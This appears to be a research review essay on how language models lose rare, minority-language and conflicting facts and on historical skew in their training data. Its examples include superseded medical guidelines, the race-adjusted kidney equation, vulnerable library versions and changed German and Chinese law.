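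*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu that compared the stages of post-training and found that training on sample answers preserved variety, while preference training reduced it. After preference training, the model gave essentially the same answer every time for 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. That may be an improvement where a question has one right answer. Post-training does not always reduce variety, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that training on sample answers can leave a model more varied than the text it is meant to match.

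In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle the minority version of a fact. They looked for facts with two conflicting accounts, such as Mother Teresa's date of birth (26 or 27 August 1910), in web pages that a quality filter would discard, and kept 1,094 for which independent sources supported both accounts. On questions about these facts, Kimi K3, the best of the 32 models tested, gave both accounts 52.4% of the time and only one 45.3% of the time.

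The researchers also counted documents for each account in a public corpus. Models were more likely to omit one account when the more common one had more documents, and more likely to give both when the rarer one did. An increase of one standard deviation in documents for the rarer account was associated with a rise of 15 percentage points in complete answers. These are correlations, and the public corpus only approximates each model's training data. Old and new medical guidance compete in the same way, although only one of them is right.

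### Facts recorded in another language

The Kenya Gazette prints its wage orders in English, but a cleaner in Nakuru may well ask about them in Swahili. The mismatch would hardly matter if a model stored each fact independently of language.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested this by further training an English base model on Persian text. A correct answer in Persian could come from the English training, from a Persian page that states the fact, or from a loose association between words. To exclude Persian pages as a source, the researchers removed every mention of the facts' subjects from the Persian corpus. To limit guessing by association, they offered wrong answers that were hard to rule out that way. Very little knowledge then transferred from English to Persian. Good coverage in English was necessary for a fact to transfer, but not sufficient.

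The test is severe because the Persian corpus no longer contained the names, and the model had to match a name in Persian script to one it had learned in Latin letters. The result is still relevant to small languages, in which many people and places have no page.

A controlled experiment in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) suggests why models fail to transfer facts between languages. Models that gave a fact correctly in one language but invented it in another had formed separate internal representations of it for each language. The separation began very early in training and depended on how easily the model could detect a passage's language and how much the language helped it predict the rest of the passage. If Swahili pages mostly discuss different things from English ones, the language is a useful clue to the content, and training puts little pressure on the model to merge the two representations.

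The barrier can also disadvantage English speakers. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) argues that the language that matters is the one in which a fact was recorded, and reports that prompting a model to work through a question in a different language changed its answers. Information about a local practice described only on Swahili pages might therefore be easier to get from a model in Swahili.

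### Training on text that models wrote

Models now write a good deal of the text on the web, and that text enters the training data of later models. Shumailov and colleagues warned in 2024 that repeated training on model output degrades a model. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes this degradation, known as *model collapse*, mainly to a gradual loss of information about the original data.

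When models train on text written by earlier models, rare content tends to disappear first. Suppose 1% of documents give account B, and a model that has learned this share exactly writes 100 new documents. The chance that none of them gives B is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, and the next model trains only on those documents, it cannot recover B. An account found in half the documents has practically no chance of being lost this way. If the model always picks the most likely answer, B is certain to vanish in the first round.

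The main reply is that new text adds to old text rather than replacing it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse no longer occurred when they kept the original data and added each round of model output to it. However, they always sampled that output at random, and they left models that always give their most likely answer for later work.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that larger models can suffer more. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two papers measure different things. *Strong Model Collapse* held the total amount of data fixed and compared a mixture with purely real data, so each synthetic item replaced a real one. Gerstgrasser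 and colleagues asked whether errors keep growing from round to round, and a mixture can produce more errors than real data without those errors growing indefinitely. *Position* (2025) likewise argues that a steady share of real data is sufficient to prevent collapse but not necessary. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can work even as the real share approaches zero, though only under certain assumptions, and constructs artificial cases in which collapse comes very quickly without them.

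Even if a model avoids collapse on average, a minority account can still become rarer in its training data. If 10 of 100 documents give account B, and each round adds 100 model-written documents that all give account A, B's share falls from 10% to 1% over nine rounds, even though the ten original documents are still there.

The reply also depends on a stock of human text, which some languages barely have. According to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40 to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of pages longer than several sentences had portions made this way. Wikipedia may be a large part of the available text in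 such languages, so a translation program's mistakes can become training examples for the next model.

404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports that Wikipedia's editors restricted some paid contributors after finding that AI translations had introduced errors. But small editions have few editors who can step in like this. None of these reports involved training a model on the affected pages, so the size of the damage to later models is unknown.

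### Would larger models close the gaps by themselves?

These errors could be temporary, because models keep growing and larger ones learn rarer facts. But growth will fix the errors only if the corpus contains the missing facts, larger models store more of them, the models recall a stored fact when asked for it, and they give the right version where the corpus contains several.

A larger model still cannot learn a statement that nobody wrote down or that a filter removed from its training data. The World Bank therefore recommends deliberate investment in text and in local AI development for the languages and places with the poorest coverage. Increasing a model's size also does not give it information about events after its training cutoff.

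There is strong evidence that larger models store rarer facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models of known size on questions in seven tiers of obscurity, and accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. In Smith and colleagues' tests, the papers correctly recalled by a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had a median of 2,419 citations, while those recalled by the version with 405 billion had a median of 806. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, got so many references right that its scores hardly varied with topic frequency.

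Even so, it scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million scholarly works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the second topic (their rounded coefficients give nearer 33 trillion). In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to do well on rare trivia, about 20,000 times the 50 trillion estimate. The tests differ, but projections so far apart are weak evidence of how large a model would need to be to handle rare topics well.

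Better training methods have not made up for small model size. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that newer models of the same size gained 0.13 points a month on these questions, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If they had improved as fast as small models have caught up on reasoning tests, they would have gained about 1.3 points a month. People who can afford only a small model will therefore benefit least from growth in model size. On the most obscure tier, the best models scored between 22 and 28%, partly through lucky guesses. Some recent models also score lower than their predecessors because they refuse more often, so a low score does not always mean that a model lacks the knowledge.

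A model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known only if the model also answered four differently worded questions, two of which reversed the fact by asking for its subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% of them without step-by-step reasoning. Rare facts were stored nearly as often as popular ones, but recall was often more than 25 points lower for rare facts.

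A larger model did not necessarily recall more of what it had stored. Reasoning before answering helped more, recovering 40 to 65% of the stored facts that the models could not recall directly. This points to a remedy other than a larger model. But Wikipedia is one of the best-covered sources, and the result may not extend to a county's wage notices.

Evidence from languages is mixed on whether newer or larger models make up for scarce text. Burkert and colleagues found that the average translation score for languages with little text rose from 0.33 to 0.51 across successive model releases, with the best recent models at about 0.74. Well-covered languages, which had little room to rise, went from 0.82 to 0.85. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which tests mathematical problems, doubling a model's size helped about as much as doubling the number of web pages in a language four times,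 though Marathi still needed a model three times larger for equivalent performance. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (Glocker, Kukk and colleagues, 2025) found that enlarging a model before adapting it to new languages helped most where text was more plentiful. Translation and arithmetic are also skills, which a model can carry over from other languages more easily than facts such as a person's birthday or a local wage.

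The argument that larger models solve the problem is weakest where sources conflict. As the Qwen3.5 models in Pan and colleagues' test grew from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, the share of questions they failed altogether fell from 81% to 8.5%. The share for which they gave both accounts rose from 1.7% to 32%, but the share for which they gave only one rose more, from 17% to 59%. Even the best answers pooled from all 32 models left 18.8% of the questions without a complete answer. A larger model also matches the proportions in its training text more closely, so if nine pages in ten give the old wage, there is no reason to expect size alone to make the model favour the new one.

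## Outdated best practice in medicine and software

When a medical guideline or a software library changes, years of articles, forum answers and copied code about the old version stay online. This creates a historical skew in training data toward the old version.

### How long the old practice keeps its majority

A simple model with invented numbers shows how slowly the balance can shift. Suppose 10,000 documents recommend a treatment on the day a new guideline replaces it with another. Writers who missed the change add 100 more each year, while 1,000 new documents a year recommend the new treatment. The totals are equal after t years, when 10,000 + 100t = 1,000t, which gives a t of about 11.

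| Years since the change | Documents for the old treatment | Documents for the new one | New one's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 5,000 | 32% |
| 11 | 11,100 | 11,000 | 50% |
| 20 | 12,000 | 20,000 | 63% |

A base model with a training cutoff in year 5 that matched these shares exactly would give the old treatment a probability of 68%. If the software always picked the most likely answer, every user would get the old treatment from models with cutoffs before about year 11, and the new one from later models.

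Frequent revisions make the problem worse. If the guidance changes again after five years and the same rates apply, then at year 10 the current treatment has the fewest documents, with 5,000 compared with 5,500 for the second and 11,000 for the first.

Real corpora are messier. New documents often mention the old treatment in order to reject it, dates in the text can help a model tell the versions apart, and a developer may train more heavily on recent pages. But older work does have more text behind it in at least one real corpus. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, searched Dolma, the open corpus behind the model OLMo 2, for the titles of thousands of medical reviews published since 2000. The oldest reviews had the most mentions, and the number fell almost steadily with each later year. (A mention of a title does not reveal which conclusion the page repeats.)

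In the extreme case, the training data contains no documents about the new practice. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. Its corpus has 54 billion tokens, 97.7% of them from books in Harvard's library and the rest from sources such as parliamentary debates and London court records. The sample answers used in post-training contained only words from the historical documents and a short list of function words. The model defines a wheel as "a circular disk, revolved by a locomotive".

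Some of the model's answers are old-fashioned even for 1913. It describes a coach as a horse-drawn vehicle, not a railway carriage, and its definition of "matches" leaves out the kind that light fires. The corpus covers the decades when those newer senses spread, so this looks like a skew towards older usage within a historical corpus, though the evidence is only one question per word.

A few of the model's answers also used information from after its cutoff. It dated the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918, and an earlier version described the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced the two answers to probable sources in long-running serials, one on mineral resources that began in 1882 and the other a journal of the House of Representatives that began in 1789. The library data gave the year each series started, so later volumes passed the date filter. Such leaks were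 rare in a test on 1,168 later events, where at most 0.6% of answers showed real knowledge of the event. But the test may understate the leakage, because the same version showed such knowledge of only 20.3% of events before the cutoff.

Developers of ordinary models face the same dating problem. Giving recent documents more weight would counter historical skew only if the developer knows when each document was written. Here, the recorded date could be wrong by more than a century.

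### Medical verdicts that changed

Cochrane, which reviews the evidence on medical questions, updates many of its reviews as new studies appear. Vladika and colleagues collected its review abstracts from 2000 to January 2024 and used a language model to turn each into a question and a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. The resulting test set, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions. The 512 cases in which the verdict changed between reviews form a second set, MedChangeQA. In 2011, for example, reviewers could not say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they had enough evidence to report a possible small benefit.

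Eight models answered the 512 questions from memory, and between 32% and 41% of their answers matched the outdated verdict. Random guessing among three verdicts would match it about a third of the time, so a better test is whether a model's answers fit the old verdicts or the new ones more closely. Six models fitted the old verdicts better, by 0.2 to 4.8 points on a 100-point score, while Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 fitted the new ones better, by 7.4 and 2.9 points.

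In this comparison, "not enough information" was the old verdict in 237 cases but the new one in only 160. A model that always gave that verdict would score about 5 points higher on the old set, a bigger lead than any of the six models had. Some of the apparent preference for old evidence could therefore be a general tendency to answer "not enough information". OLMo 2's results also fit the document-count explanation poorly, since it favoured the new verdicts although its corpus mentions older reviews more often.

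The models' explanations are stronger evidence. Vladika and colleagues read many of them and found that outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong verdict, with some models citing reviews more than a decade old. The training cutoff cannot account for most of this, because the models' training text ended in 2023 and nearly all the new verdicts date from before that year.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, separated old knowledge from guesswork more clearly. Their TempoMed-Bench test has 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that changed between two versions of a clinical guideline. Each question offers the current recommendation, the older one, two plausible but wrong alternatives, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the older one 15.1%, and the two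 wrong alternatives a combined 2.9%. If its mistakes were random, it would have chosen the wrong alternatives about twice as often as the older recommendation, but it chose them about a fifth as often. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, chose the older recommendation 25.3% of the time and the wrong alternatives 14.0%.

Accuracy also declined gradually as the current guidelines got newer, without the sharp drop at the models' cutoffs that staleness alone would produce. The document model predicts this gradual decline, because people have had less time to write about a guideline issued two years before the cutoff than about one issued ten years before.

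The researchers then changed the year in each question to ask what the older guideline had recommended. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level on the current guidelines. At first sight this contradicts the Cochrane result, where models seemed to give old verdicts without being asked for them.

The two results are compatible if models learn both recommendations but only weakly associate each with its dates. A model then tends to give whichever version it associates most strongly with the subject, even if the question names a different year. That is usually the current version if the revision is old and well publicised, but it may be the earlier version if the revision is recent.

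Another experiment by Guan and colleagues supports this reading. For guidelines with exactly two versions, they asked models whether they agreed with each version's statement as of each year from 2000 to 2026. Correct answers would switch from the old statement to the new one in the year of the revision. GPT-5's answers did so in 3.6% of cases and followed no coherent pattern in 78%. In 22% of cases, GPT-4.1 endorsed the current statement and rejected the old one for every year, including the years before the current guideline existed.

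The year given in a question has some effect on models' answers. In one run, GPT-5 answered 79.7% of questions correctly about the current guidelines and 37.7% about the older ones. If it had ignored the year, it would have given the same answers both times, and at most 20.3% could have been right for the older guidelines, because the correct answers differ.

Guan and colleagues suggest that training may cause models to forget historical guidelines. That would explain the poor recall, but not why GPT-5 so often gives the older recommendation when it is wrong about current guidelines. *Recency bias* is the preference for a newer version where the older one applies. It matters when a doctor reviews whether a 2018 prescription followed the guidance of the time, and it also occurs with statutes, where a dispute may depend on the law in force years earlier.

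If models struggle to tell versions of a guideline apart, training that compares the versions directly should help. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) tried this with cancer guidelines in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*. They showed a small model, Qwen3-4B, current recommendations and asked whether each was correct. Whenever it rejected one, they recorded the answer it gave instead and its explanation of the difference. They then turned these contrasts into training questions in four formats and trained a separate copy of the model on each format.

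The best format grouped several related cases around one shared list of possible answers, so the model had to work out which recommendation belonged to which patient. It raised accuracy at assigning cancer stages from 57.6% to 64.8%, while the other three formats reached 61.5 to 62.7%. All four contained the contrasts, so their arrangement mattered as well as their content. However, the rejected alternatives came from the model's own answers, and some may never have been official guidance. The experiment therefore supports training on contrasts in general more than it supports training on contrasts between old and new guidance.

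The same study shows how an outdated test can hide an improvement. After the training, the model's accuracy on lung cancer cases rose from 44.8% to 58.4% under current standards. On an older benchmark whose lung cancer answers are largely outdated, its score fell from 32.7% to 23.2%.

### Race in the kidney equation

Doctors use a patient's level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. The first widely used equation, published in 1999, took into account whether the patient was African American. Its developers reasoned that Black people have more muscle on average, a belief that *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* calls a misconception without evidence. A 2009 successor still multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159, which turns a result of 52 into 60. A higher number means healthier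 kidneys, so the adjustment could hide disease and delay treatment.

A race-free equation followed in 2021, with the backing of American kidney organisations. When the hospital group Mass General Brigham dropped the race adjustment, it reclassified one in three of its Black patients, according to *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism*. Vyas and Levy (2026), in *From Recommendation to Reality*, count at least eight clinical algorithms that have lost their race adjustment since 2020.

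In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) tested whether chatbots still repeated outdated race-based practices. They put nine questions to ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Claude, five times each, between May and August 2023. When asked how to calculate kidney function, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes included race by default, even though the question did not mention it, and some answers defended this with the false claim that Black people have more muscle mass. For lung capacity, race-based answers appeared only when the question mentioned race.

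All four chatbots correctly denied that white people have larger brains than Black people, but all gave false information about differences in skin thickness. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human ratings in post-training may have corrected the best-known misconceptions but not more technical ones. The developers disclose too little about the models' training for anyone to confirm this.

*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* later tested Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model, on the same questions. The answers rejected the race-based premise about lung capacity and brain size but still had some of the other problems.

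In 2026 Han, Kim and colleagues, in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured the size of the adjustment. They invented 20,000 patients with different ages, sexes, creatinine levels and races (Black or white), and asked three models to estimate each patient's kidney function. They then fitted the models' estimates to the form of the medical equation:

estimate = μ × min(C/α, 1)^β₁ × max(C/α, 1)^β₂ × γ^age × δ (if female) × ε (if Black)

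C is the patient's creatinine level and α is a fixed reference level for each sex. The fit determines the values of the other Greek letters. If a model does not include race, ε is 1.

| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients (ε) |
|---|---|
| Abandoned 2009 equation | 1.159 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

GPT-4's adjustment for race nearly matched the abandoned one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was larger, and Gemini 1.5 Pro made almost none. The cause may differ between GPT-4 and Claude. According to OpenAI, most of GPT-4's training text ends in September 2021, the year the race-free equation came out, so outdated training text could explain much of its result. The Claude version dates from October 2024, so historical skew is the likelier explanation for its result. Every prompt stated the patient's race, which may have led the models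 to factor it in. All three models are at least two years old, so the experiment does not show whether current models still make the adjustment.

### Old library versions in new code

Most programs rely on *libraries*, packages of ready-made code that other people maintain. Each release has a version number, and a programmer can specify which version to install. Old releases often have security flaws that later ones fix, and public catalogues list the flaws and the versions they affect.

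Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, studied which versions of software libraries language models choose. Their test set, PinTrace, consists of 1,000 Python programming questions from Stack Overflow, covering 267 libraries. Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote code for each question and had to note a version number beside every library. Depending on the model, between 36.7% and 55.7% of the tasks included at least one library version with a known security flaw. Of the flawed versions, 63 to 75% had a high or critical risk rating in vulnerability catalogues.

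The models' choices clustered on a few releases. The popular library `requests` has more than fifty releases, but 75% of the version numbers the models gave for it were 2.31.0. The median version each model chose was released 9 to 31 months before the model's training cutoff. Wang and colleagues say this happens because a release that has been out for years appears in far more manuals and project files than a new one, the same build-up of text as in the document model.

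Two findings point to historical skew rather than staleness. The first is that between 72% and 91% of the distinct flaws in each model's chosen versions were public before that model's cutoff. A flaw discovered after the cutoff is a case of staleness. For the others, a warning already existed and could have been in the corpus, but many more files used the flawed version without comment.

A later cutoff also did not reliably bring newer choices. Kimi K2.5, with a cutoff of April 2024, had a median choice from July 2023. Qwen3.5-397B had a cutoff 21 months later, yet its median choice dated from June 2023. If missing information were the main cause, the later cutoff should have helped. This comparison is uncertain, however, because the researchers got both cutoff dates by prompting the models themselves.

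A representation gap may also contribute, because a single entry in a security catalogue may appear too rarely in training data for a model to connect it with a version number. That would explain why telling models to avoid versions with known flaws changed little. The share of affected tasks fell from 46.2% to 44.0% for GPT-5.4 and rose from 50.5% to 54.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These models answered from memory, whereas a coding agent can look up the current release.

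The overall share of flawed tasks probably overstates how often the models chose badly. Only libraries with at least one recorded flaw were eligible for the test, and when a model gave no version, the researchers filled in the newest release as of February 2026. This rule probably accounts for most appearances of Django 6.0.1, the most common flawed entry, which is too new for most of the models to have known. The rule affects the argument about dates less, and it probably lowers the share of flaws that were public before the cutoffs, because flaws in such new releases mostly came to light afterwards.

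About three-quarters of the questions dated from 2020 to 2022, so a model might reasonably have chosen older versions to match them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the median choices were mostly newer than the questions.

The same problem affects individual functions. A *deprecated* function still works, but the library's developers advise against using it and often plan to remove it. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) found that all the models it tested had problems with deprecated functions when completing code, and that the surrounding code influenced how often the models used these functions. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, gave four GPT and Llama models more than 400,000 prompts and found that they often recommended outdated components. Some of these components had moved to a new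 address, which could let an attacker take over the old address and send malicious code to every program still using it.

### When the old version is the right one

An old version can be the right choice. Li and Gao point out that developers sometimes need code that works with an older system. If a hospital laboratory runs an instrument on Python 3.8 and its programmer asks for code that will run there, a library release from 2021 may be the best answer, and the newest release may not install.

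The right choice depends heavily on the system, as Wang and colleagues found when they ran code for a second set of tasks under several versions of Python. With the library releases that DeepSeek-V3.2 named, 91% of the tasks passed the installation and compatibility checks on Python 3.10, but only 34% did on Python 3.12, which had dropped a component that many older libraries need. In another condition, GPT-5.4 mostly left out version numbers and the researchers filled in the newest releases. Its code passed in 92% of tasks on Python 3.12 but in only 3% on Python 3.8, so always using the newest release would almost never work for the laboratory.

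Historical skew is a property of the corpus, and an old answer does not prove that skew caused a mistake. The same version number can be a sound choice for the laboratory and an outdated default for a new website. One way to check for skew is to repeat the request but name a different system. If the answer is based on compatibility, it should change, but if it follows the most common text, the model will tend to give the same version each time.

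Models have difficulty writing code for a specific library version, much as they do recalling a medical guideline from a specific year. Wang and colleagues cite GitChameleon 2.0, a test of 328 programming problems that each specify a library version. The best systems solved only 48 to 51% of them.

Compatibility and security can also conflict. For 95% of the flawed versions in PinTrace, every release in the same major series (all those numbered 2.x, for example) had at least one known flaw. Moving to another series often means rewriting code, and the laboratory's instrument may not allow it. A programmer may then have good reason to keep a flawed version and protect the machine another way, such as by disconnecting it from the internet, but they can only make that choice if they know about the flaw.

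## Laws and regulations that have changed

The correct answer to a legal question can depend on the date. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives language models an invented case in which a German tenant receives notice to leave and emails an objection to the landlord on 20 February 2025. The landlord rejects it because it is not a hand-signed letter. Until the end of 2024, the German Civil Code required the tenant to object in writing, which ruled out a simple email. Since 1 January 2025 it has required only "text form", which includes email, so the objection is valid.

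A model that classifies the objection as invalid has applied the old rule. If the rule changed after the model's training cutoff, the error is staleness. If the email had instead been sent in February 2024, a model that classified the objection as valid would be applying today's rule to a time before it existed, which is recency bias. A model could also output that the tenant needed a notary, which neither version of the rule required. A rule or value that never applied may be invented, or it may come from another country's law.

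Newer training text can correct staleness, but it does not reduce recency bias and could make it worse. An answer based on the old rule may come from staleness or from historical skew, as with the clinical guidelines and software versions. Telling these apart requires knowing when the model's knowledge of that particular law ends.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers usually state one training cutoff for a whole model. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines a separate effective cutoff for each resource, such as Wikipedia or a tax code, as the date of the version that the model matches best. In the paper's example, someone asks a model for tax advice. The developer advertises a 2023 cutoff, but the model's knowledge of the tax code dates from 2022.

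The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They calculated each model's perplexity (how poorly it predicts a text) on the opening of every version and averaged the results by month, excluding the most extreme values. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff. For three models trained on the Pile, a public corpus with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, the method correctly gave March 2020. For RedPajama, whose corpus included a copy from March 2023, it gave 2019.

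RedPajama's corpus also contained several web crawls. Cheng and colleagues found that new crawls contain a lot of old text, and that programs for removing duplicates miss copies that differ slightly. The 2023 articles were in the corpus, but older versions outnumbered them. An early effective cutoff can therefore indicate historical skew, even when the corpus includes the current text.

This method needs the model's probabilities, which outsiders can usually get only for open models. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used only the models' answers. They asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, had another model score the answers from 0 to 2, and used a statistical program to find the dates when the average score changed abruptly.

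For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before the stated cutoff of July 2024. When asked for its cutoff, the model gave September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, close to its stated cutoff of January 2025. Refusals account for part of these drops, because the model declined 29% of questions before the first drop, 47% between the two and 95% after the second. It may therefore have learned more about recent events than its answers show.

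The questions all came from American and British news outlets, so the dates may not apply to German or Kenyan law. Far fewer people read about a statute than about a celebrity's death, so the model's knowledge of statutes could stop much earlier.

In another example, Pęzik and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 70B, which has a stated cutoff of December 2023, about factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. The European Union had set this level as its limit in February 2024. The model used outdated American standards with higher, less protective thresholds, and its answer expressed no doubt that they were current. The cutoff explains why it missed the European limit but not why it used American standards, and a model with a later cutoff could have used them too.

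### German statutes, from memory and with documents

Prior and colleagues compiled questions like the tenant's for six German statutes, including the Civil Code, the Code of Criminal Procedure and the Income Tax Act. A language model drafted 697 questions from dated versions of the statutes, and legal experts accepted 312, rejecting any for which the old and new versions led to the same result. Of the accepted questions, 115 depend on changes that took effect after 1 November 2024, by which time the training data of the two models tested on them had ended. The other 197 depend on an older version of the law.

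The models answered from memory in one setting and could search the web in another. The other two settings used a database that recorded when each version of a provision was in force. Software read the date in the question and discarded the versions that did not apply then. In one of these settings, the software then retrieved the sections most similar in meaning to the question. In the other, the model chose sections from the statute's table of contents.

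A separate model graded each answer's outcome and legal reasoning. The table shows what percentage of answers to the 115 questions about recent changes received full marks.

| Setting | ChatGPT-5.1: outcome | ChatGPT-5.1: reasoning | Claude Sonnet 3.7: outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 40.0 | 0.0 | 24.3 | 0.0 |
| Web search | 47.0 | 3.5 | 63.5 | 17.4 |
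| Date filter, sections chosen by similarity | 83.5 | 49.6 | 87.0 | 51.3 |
| Date filter, sections chosen from the contents | 83.5 | 46.1 | 83.5 | 49.6 |

Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 got 40% of outcomes right but never gave a fully correct chain of reasoning. Prior and colleagues explain that many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, such as valid or invalid, so a guess is right half the time. In the tenant's case, a model could correctly say that the objection is valid, but for the wrong reason that an email counts as a written letter. That reasoning misstates the old law and overlooks the new one.

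A score below 50% also makes sense, because the two versions of the law always lead to different results and a model that applied the old version perfectly would get every outcome wrong. A mixture of old law applied correctly and mistakes that happened to give the right outcome could easily produce 40%. The zero for reasoning slightly understates ChatGPT-5.1's performance, since it counts only full marks. The model's average reasoning score was about 0.2 out of 1, and it applied the right version of the law in 14% of its answers. Legislatures usually publish an amendment before it takes effect, so some of the new wording may have reached the training corpus in time.

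Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored lower when answering from memory partly because it declined to answer 22 of the 115 questions, as models were instructed to do when they lacked the information. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined, so a tenant who relied on it would have had no warning when it didn't know the answer.

The questions about older law went to newer models. In one question, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 although a judge is available. This was unlawful at the time, but a change in August 2017 made it lawful. When a question depended on a single provision, Claude Opus 4.5 got 35% of outcomes right from memory and ChatGPT-5.2 got 50%. Their reasoning was fully correct in 4% and 12% of answers, respectively. These scores are about as poor as those on recent changes, although the older law had been public for years. A training cutoff is therefore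 only part of the reason models do badly on German statutes from memory.

### Chinese judgments and the pull of the newer law

Each German question stated the relevant date, but in a real dispute someone has to work out which date is relevant. China's Civil Code replaced a group of separate statutes in 2021, but it generally does not apply to earlier events. A court hearing a dispute in 2023 about a guarantee given in 2016 may therefore have to apply a repealed statute.

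Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, built a test from 51,956 Chinese civil judgments issued between 2022 and 2024. Half cite the old statutes and half cite the Code. The models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims without the court's reasoning, and had to list the provisions that applied. The score for a case is

score = provisions cited in the right version ÷ provisions cited by the model, the court or both

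If the court cites two provisions and the model cites three, with one in common, the score is 1/4.

In the main test, each of nine models answered four random samples of 100 old-law and 100 new-law cases. All nine averaged above 0.70 on the new-law cases and below 0.25 on the old-law cases. GPT-5.4 scored highest on old law, at 0.237, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.014. Depending on the model, 69 to 94% of the errors were citations of the Code where an old statute governed, and at most 14% were citations of an old statute where the Code governed.

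Lawyers had written about the old statutes for years before the Code existed, so if models followed the amount of text, one might expect them to favour the old statutes. Perhaps so much was written about the statutes' repeal that models learned to treat them as obsolete. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they leave open whether post-training contributes to the preference for the Code.

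Quizzes tested whether the models lacked legal knowledge. In one, models read a provision and chose which of two statutes it came from, and they were right 88 to 100% of the time. In another, they chose between the Code and earlier law under a stated condition, for example when the events took place before the Code and no exception applied. All nine models scored above 80% on this quiz.

The quizzes alone aren't conclusive, because choosing between two options is easier than recalling an old article number. The tests with hints provide stronger evidence. A short hint reminded the model to consider when the events happened and whether the law applied retroactively, but it included no rule for choosing a version and nothing about the case. A longer hint added a summary of the rules, including the exceptions that let the Code apply to earlier events. These are some of the scores on old-law cases.

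| Model | No hint | Short hint | Longer hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning effort | 0.082 | 0.444 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.092 | 0.394 | 0.436 |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 0.028 | 0.386 | 0.512 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 0.014 | 0.113 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 0.292 | 0.264 | 0.164 |

The short hint supplied no law, so the models that improved must already have had the knowledge needed for their additional correct answers, but they didn't use it without a prompt to check the dates. In four models that Huang and colleagues examined more closely, the hints also made the models less certain about the next word at points where their reasoning mentioned a statute or its period of validity. This fits the idea that they had been settling on the Code too quickly.

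The hints helped Claude Opus 4.6 only a little, made one model worse, and left the others well short of their new-law scores. Difficulty recalling old provisions may explain part of the remaining gap. More reasoning without a hint raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.021 to 0.237 but made almost no difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

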